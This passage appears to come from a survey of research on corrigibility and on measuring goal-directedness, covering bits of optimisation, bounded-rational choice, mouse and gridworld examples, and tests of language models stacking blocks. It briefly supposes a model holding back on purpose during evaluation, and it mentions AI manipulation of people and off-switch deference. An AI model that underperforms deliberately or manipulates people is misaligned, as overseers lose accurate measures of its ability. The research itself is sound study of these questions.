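*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The penalty is the average change in what the agent expects the auxiliary values to be. Nayebi ranks this penalty below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the agent's ordinary task. With large enough gaps between the weights, no gain on the task can justify breaking a higher rule. This ranking is close to the kind of list that Wentworth and Lorell hoped to replace with one idea. In a one-step model, Nayebi proves that the agent's best policy is always to wait for a person's decision when it can. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility alone does not guarantee a good result for people, so the proof that people benefit adds assumptions, such as that the person switches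 the agent off whenever its action looks worse than stopping.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Steven Byrnes classed Wentworth and Lorell's proposal as a way of minimising an agent's impact. Byrnes wants a definition that separates manipulating people from giving them good advice, and argues that limiting impact can't provide one because manipulation and good advice can both change what people want. Even telling someone a plain fact can greatly change their goals. Byrnes also sets aside attainable utility preservation because it treats people's choices as uncaused, although an AI system could influence their causes.

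Wentworth replied with a new version of the argument. A general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into subproblems, each with its own solver. One solver could often do better by taking over another and making it work on the first solver's subproblem. If solvers did this constantly, the whole system could not handle complicated problems, so a capable system must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth admits that this shows only that such a constraint probably exists, not what it is.

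Byrnes doubts that people's minds have such separate parts. Someone with a wet wool sweater and ten minutes before going out might think of drying it on the highest heat, but reject the idea because the sweater would shrink and they want to look nice. Byrnes thinks the larger goal stays in the background while they work on the smaller one, much as someone looking at one part of a painting interprets it in light of the rest. Wentworth answers that people often do lose track of the larger goal and focus entirely on a subgoal that no longer serves it. Byrnes agrees but says they usually notice the failure later and learn from it.

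If Byrnes is right about how people plan, the sweater is safe because its owner checks the plan against the final goal. An agent without a final goal could not make this check, and would need the general constraints that Wentworth and Lorell are still looking for.

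## Measuring how far a goal narrows behaviour

A simple measure of narrowing is the number of times the options halve. If a goal reduces N options to n, the narrowing is log₂(N/n) bits. The traveller's options fall from ten to two, a narrowing of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

When options are removed in stages, the bits for each stage add up. The budget reduces the traveller's options from ten to eight, which is 0.32 bits. Removing the two options with no chance of success adds 0.42 bits, and the risk limit, which reduces the remaining six options to two, adds 1.58. The budget would apply whatever the traveller wanted, so the goal and its risk limit account for only 2 of the 2.3 bits.

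### How the count changes the answer

The number of bits depends on how the analyst lists the options, even when the traveller's situation is the same. Suppose three trains would each get the traveller there in time. Listing them separately gives 12 options, four of them admissible, and the narrowing falls to 1.6 bits. Listing three walking routes separately instead gives 12 options, two of them admissible, and the narrowing rises to 2.6 bits.

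*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies a similar calculation to outcomes. The analyst ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, counts those at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divides by the total. Optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. With a threshold goal, all successes rank equally, so any success scores the logarithm of one over the share of outcomes that are successes.

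This measure also requires weighting the outcomes. On the 3×3 board, a piece that finishes in the opposite corner after four moves can get three different scores, depending on the weighting.

| What the analyst treats as equally likely | Share that finish in the opposite corner | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The five possible end points | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| The 48 paths | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| The moves available at each step | 1/9 | 3.17 |

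The last row describes a piece that moves at random, which is often the most natural comparison. Such a piece reaches the corner one time in nine, so a single success may be luck. Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that something was steering towards the result, because the result would otherwise be surprising. A commenter points out that the strength of this evidence depends on how well an optimiser would have done. If any optimiser would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 is evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance produces such a good result only once in 1,024 tries.

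The score also doesn't measure how much the agent gained. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI system whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Another of Yudkowsky's readers asks what separates optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely things. Researchers have looked for a utility-based measure as widely useful as Claude Shannon's measure of information, but *Optimisation Measures* (2023) presents evidence that this approach is unpromising.

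### When narrowing has a cost

So far, an option has been either in or out. Real agents often just become more likely to choose some options than others, and working out which to favour takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent that starts with a default behaviour p₀, the probability of each action before it has thought about the decision. Thinking changes these probabilities to p. The agent chooses p to maximise

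the sum of p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × the sum of p(a) × log(p(a)/p₀(a)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new behaviour is from the default. The number β sets how cheaply the agent can change its behaviour. The solution is

p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0, the agent keeps its default behaviour. As β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

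The logarithm follows from three assumptions about how to measure the narrowing of a set of possibilities. The measure depends only on how probable the smaller set was, it is higher for less probable sets, and its values for successive cuts add up. Ortega and Braun prove that only a multiple of the logarithm meets all three.

Suppose there are eight options, all equally likely by default. One succeeds and has a utility of 1, and the others have a utility of 0. The chance of success is then exp(β) / (exp(β) + 7).

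| β | Chance of success | Divergence from default, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 74% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 95% | 2.61 |
| No limit | 100% | 3 |

The formula uses natural logarithms, so 1.45 bits count as 1.005 units and 3 bits as 2.08. With β at 3, the agent's behaviour scores 0.74 − 1.005/3 = 0.41. Certainty would score only 1 − 2.08/3 = 0.31, because the last improvements add less to the first term than to the penalty subtracted from it.

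An agent with little capacity to process information therefore narrows its behaviour less than its goal warrants. Limiting the risk of failure to 10% takes at least 2.25 bits here. An agent that can process only 1.45 bits can't meet that limit, even though one of its eight options is certain to succeed.

The number of bits the agent needs also depends on the default. If habit or training already leads it to the right option half the time, then with β at 3 it chooses that option 95% of the time and uses only 0.72 bits. But if the default gives an option zero probability, as when a traveller has never heard of the bus, the agent never chooses it, however large β is.

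*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) shows how a random search can produce this behaviour. The agent draws an option from its default distribution and accepts it with a probability that depends on the option's utility. In the example with β at 3, it would always accept the successful option and accept a failing one with probability exp(−3), about 5%. It would need 5.9 draws on average, compared with 8 if it accepted only the successful option. The number of draws depends on the share of good options, not their number. In a simulation with a million options, the agent found a good one after inspecting only a tiny fraction of them.

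The divergence does not count those draws, and the effort a decision takes depends on the method. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) compares checking a list item by item with repeatedly halving a sorted list, which takes fewer steps. The paper therefore studies a family of effort measures that all increase as the agent becomes more certain what to do. Under many of them, an agent can save effort by first choosing a group of options and then choosing within it. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence this saves nothing, because choosing one half of the eight options takes 1 bit and choosing one of the remaining four takes 2, which adds up to the same 3 bits. Gottwald and Braun suggest that this divergence may represent the part of the effort that no strategy can remove.

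### Scoring behaviour against a goal

An observer usually sees an agent's behaviour and has to infer its goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer needs to test how well a particular goal predicts what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, defines a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The score takes four steps to calculate.

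1. **Propose a goal.** Give the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. **Predict behaviour at every level of skill.** For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these predictions have the same exponential form as Ortega and Braun's, with an even default.
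3. **Pick the best prediction.** Here it is that the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
4. **Compare it with a random guess.** The average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. For a fifty-fifty guess it is −0.69. The difference of 0.19, or 0.28 bits, is the score.

The highest score for one choice between two moves is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. When the prediction matches the behaviour exactly, as it does here, the score equals the divergence from random choice. The agent with eight options and β = 3 would score 1.45 bits.

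A score for a particular goal can be much lower than the total narrowing, as some other mice show.

| Mouse | How often it moves towards the cheese | Score for the cheese, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.28 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 1 |

A mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it will go. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because its failures are systematic. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such avoidance a negative score instead.

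When the observer doesn't know the goal, the method tries many utility functions and keeps the highest score. The observer still has to choose what those functions are about. If they can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very informative.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the method on a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. They scored agents that acted optimally for goals of different sizes. The score for the agent's true goal was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so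 a goal containing only those squares predicted its route better than its true goal did. An observer can therefore infer a narrower goal than the agent has.

An agent's behaviour may not show whether its goal is final or instrumental. Suppose an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent then scores at least as highly for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but it also means a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake.

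### Goals, mistakes and weak agents

Morgan Rogers's *Goal-directedness* argues that an explanation by goals has to include the agent's limits. If we leave them out and judge explanations only by how well they predict outcomes, we can attribute the wrong goal. A wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water presumably wants the sugar, but "it wants to be in the trap" better predicts where it ends up. Similarly, a weak chess player who usually loses may seem to be trying to lose. Rogers distinguishes three kinds of limits.

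- **Reasoning.** A chess program can calculate only so many positions per move, and may judge them by a crude rule such as counting pieces.
- **Knowledge.** A player of liar's dice can't see the other players' dice.
- **Beliefs.** The wasp overestimates its chance of getting out of the trap.

Wanting sugar explains the wasp's behaviour well once its false belief is included. An agent's limits can also explain choices that look like odd preferences. Suppose sweet berries are worth 2 to an animal and poisonous ones −100, and it can't tell them apart. If more than one berry in 51 is poisonous, the animal does best to avoid both kinds. An observer who can see the difference might wrongly conclude that it dislikes sweet berries.

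Limits can explain too much. An observer could claim that a chess champion wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing. Rogers conjectures that an analyst could fit any behaviour by making just one part of the explanation complicated enough, whether the goal, the agent's picture of the world, its knowledge or its reasoning. Rogers therefore proposes counting the complexity of both the limits and the goal. This favours "It wants to win and looks two moves ahead" over a list of special blunders, one for each lost game, because only the first is short and predicts future games.

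Even simple limits can be hard to tell apart from a lack of interest. In Ortega and Braun's formula, behaviour depends only on β multiplied by utility, so different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. The table uses the eight options again.

| Agent | β | Utility of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with no goal | 30 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Very weak, with a goal | 0.03 | 1 | 12.8% |
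| Strong, with a mild preference | 30 | 0.1 | 74% |
| Weaker, with a stronger preference | 3 | 1 | 74% |

An observer would need to see tens of thousands of choices to tell the first two agents apart, and could never distinguish the last two by watching this task. MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't help, because they designed it not to depend on the scale of the utility function. The observer needs separate evidence of what the agent can do.

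### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, collected such evidence by testing each model's abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A score of 1 means the model uses all its relevant ability, even if it does the task badly. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds a tower of 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

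The experiments took place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For blocks of 9 and 9.5 cm, comparing single readings would give the right order only about 65% of the time, while comparing averages of ten readings would give it 89% of the time.

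The model had four main tasks. In the first, it had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The third added building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of these, so the model also had to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues also tested each skill alone, such as estimating one block's height, and ran 10,000 simulations per setting to estimate how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task.

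They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. In another run, it measured the two tallest of four blocks four times each and built the best possible tower.

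High ability and high goal-directedness did not always go together. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building towers on request, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

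The length of the conversation was not the main cause of the gap. When Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Encouragement had some effect but did not close the gap. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the first task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

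The score measures a model's behaviour only against the goal in its instructions. Training may also have taught the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be serving those goals well. The method also assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If a model holds back there too, the test underestimates its ability and gives it too high a score. Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models systematically, because they often invented the simulated world's replies, so the results may not apply to later models.

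Another way to separate ability from motivation is to look inside the model. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that goal-directedness is about what a system does, but that checking for it probably requires knowing how the system works, because nobody can observe its behaviour in every situation.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence from a model's behaviour and its internal activity. The researchers had a language model find its way to a goal on a grid and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They varied the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals. The model did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when they changed a grid without making it harder. They then used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity,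 and found a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and signs of plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map and these plans. As the model reasoned, its internal activity carried less information about the map and more about the next move.

Probes like these could help with cases like the wasp's. If an agent walks to the wrong square and its internal map puts the goal there, the likely cause is a false belief about where the goal is.
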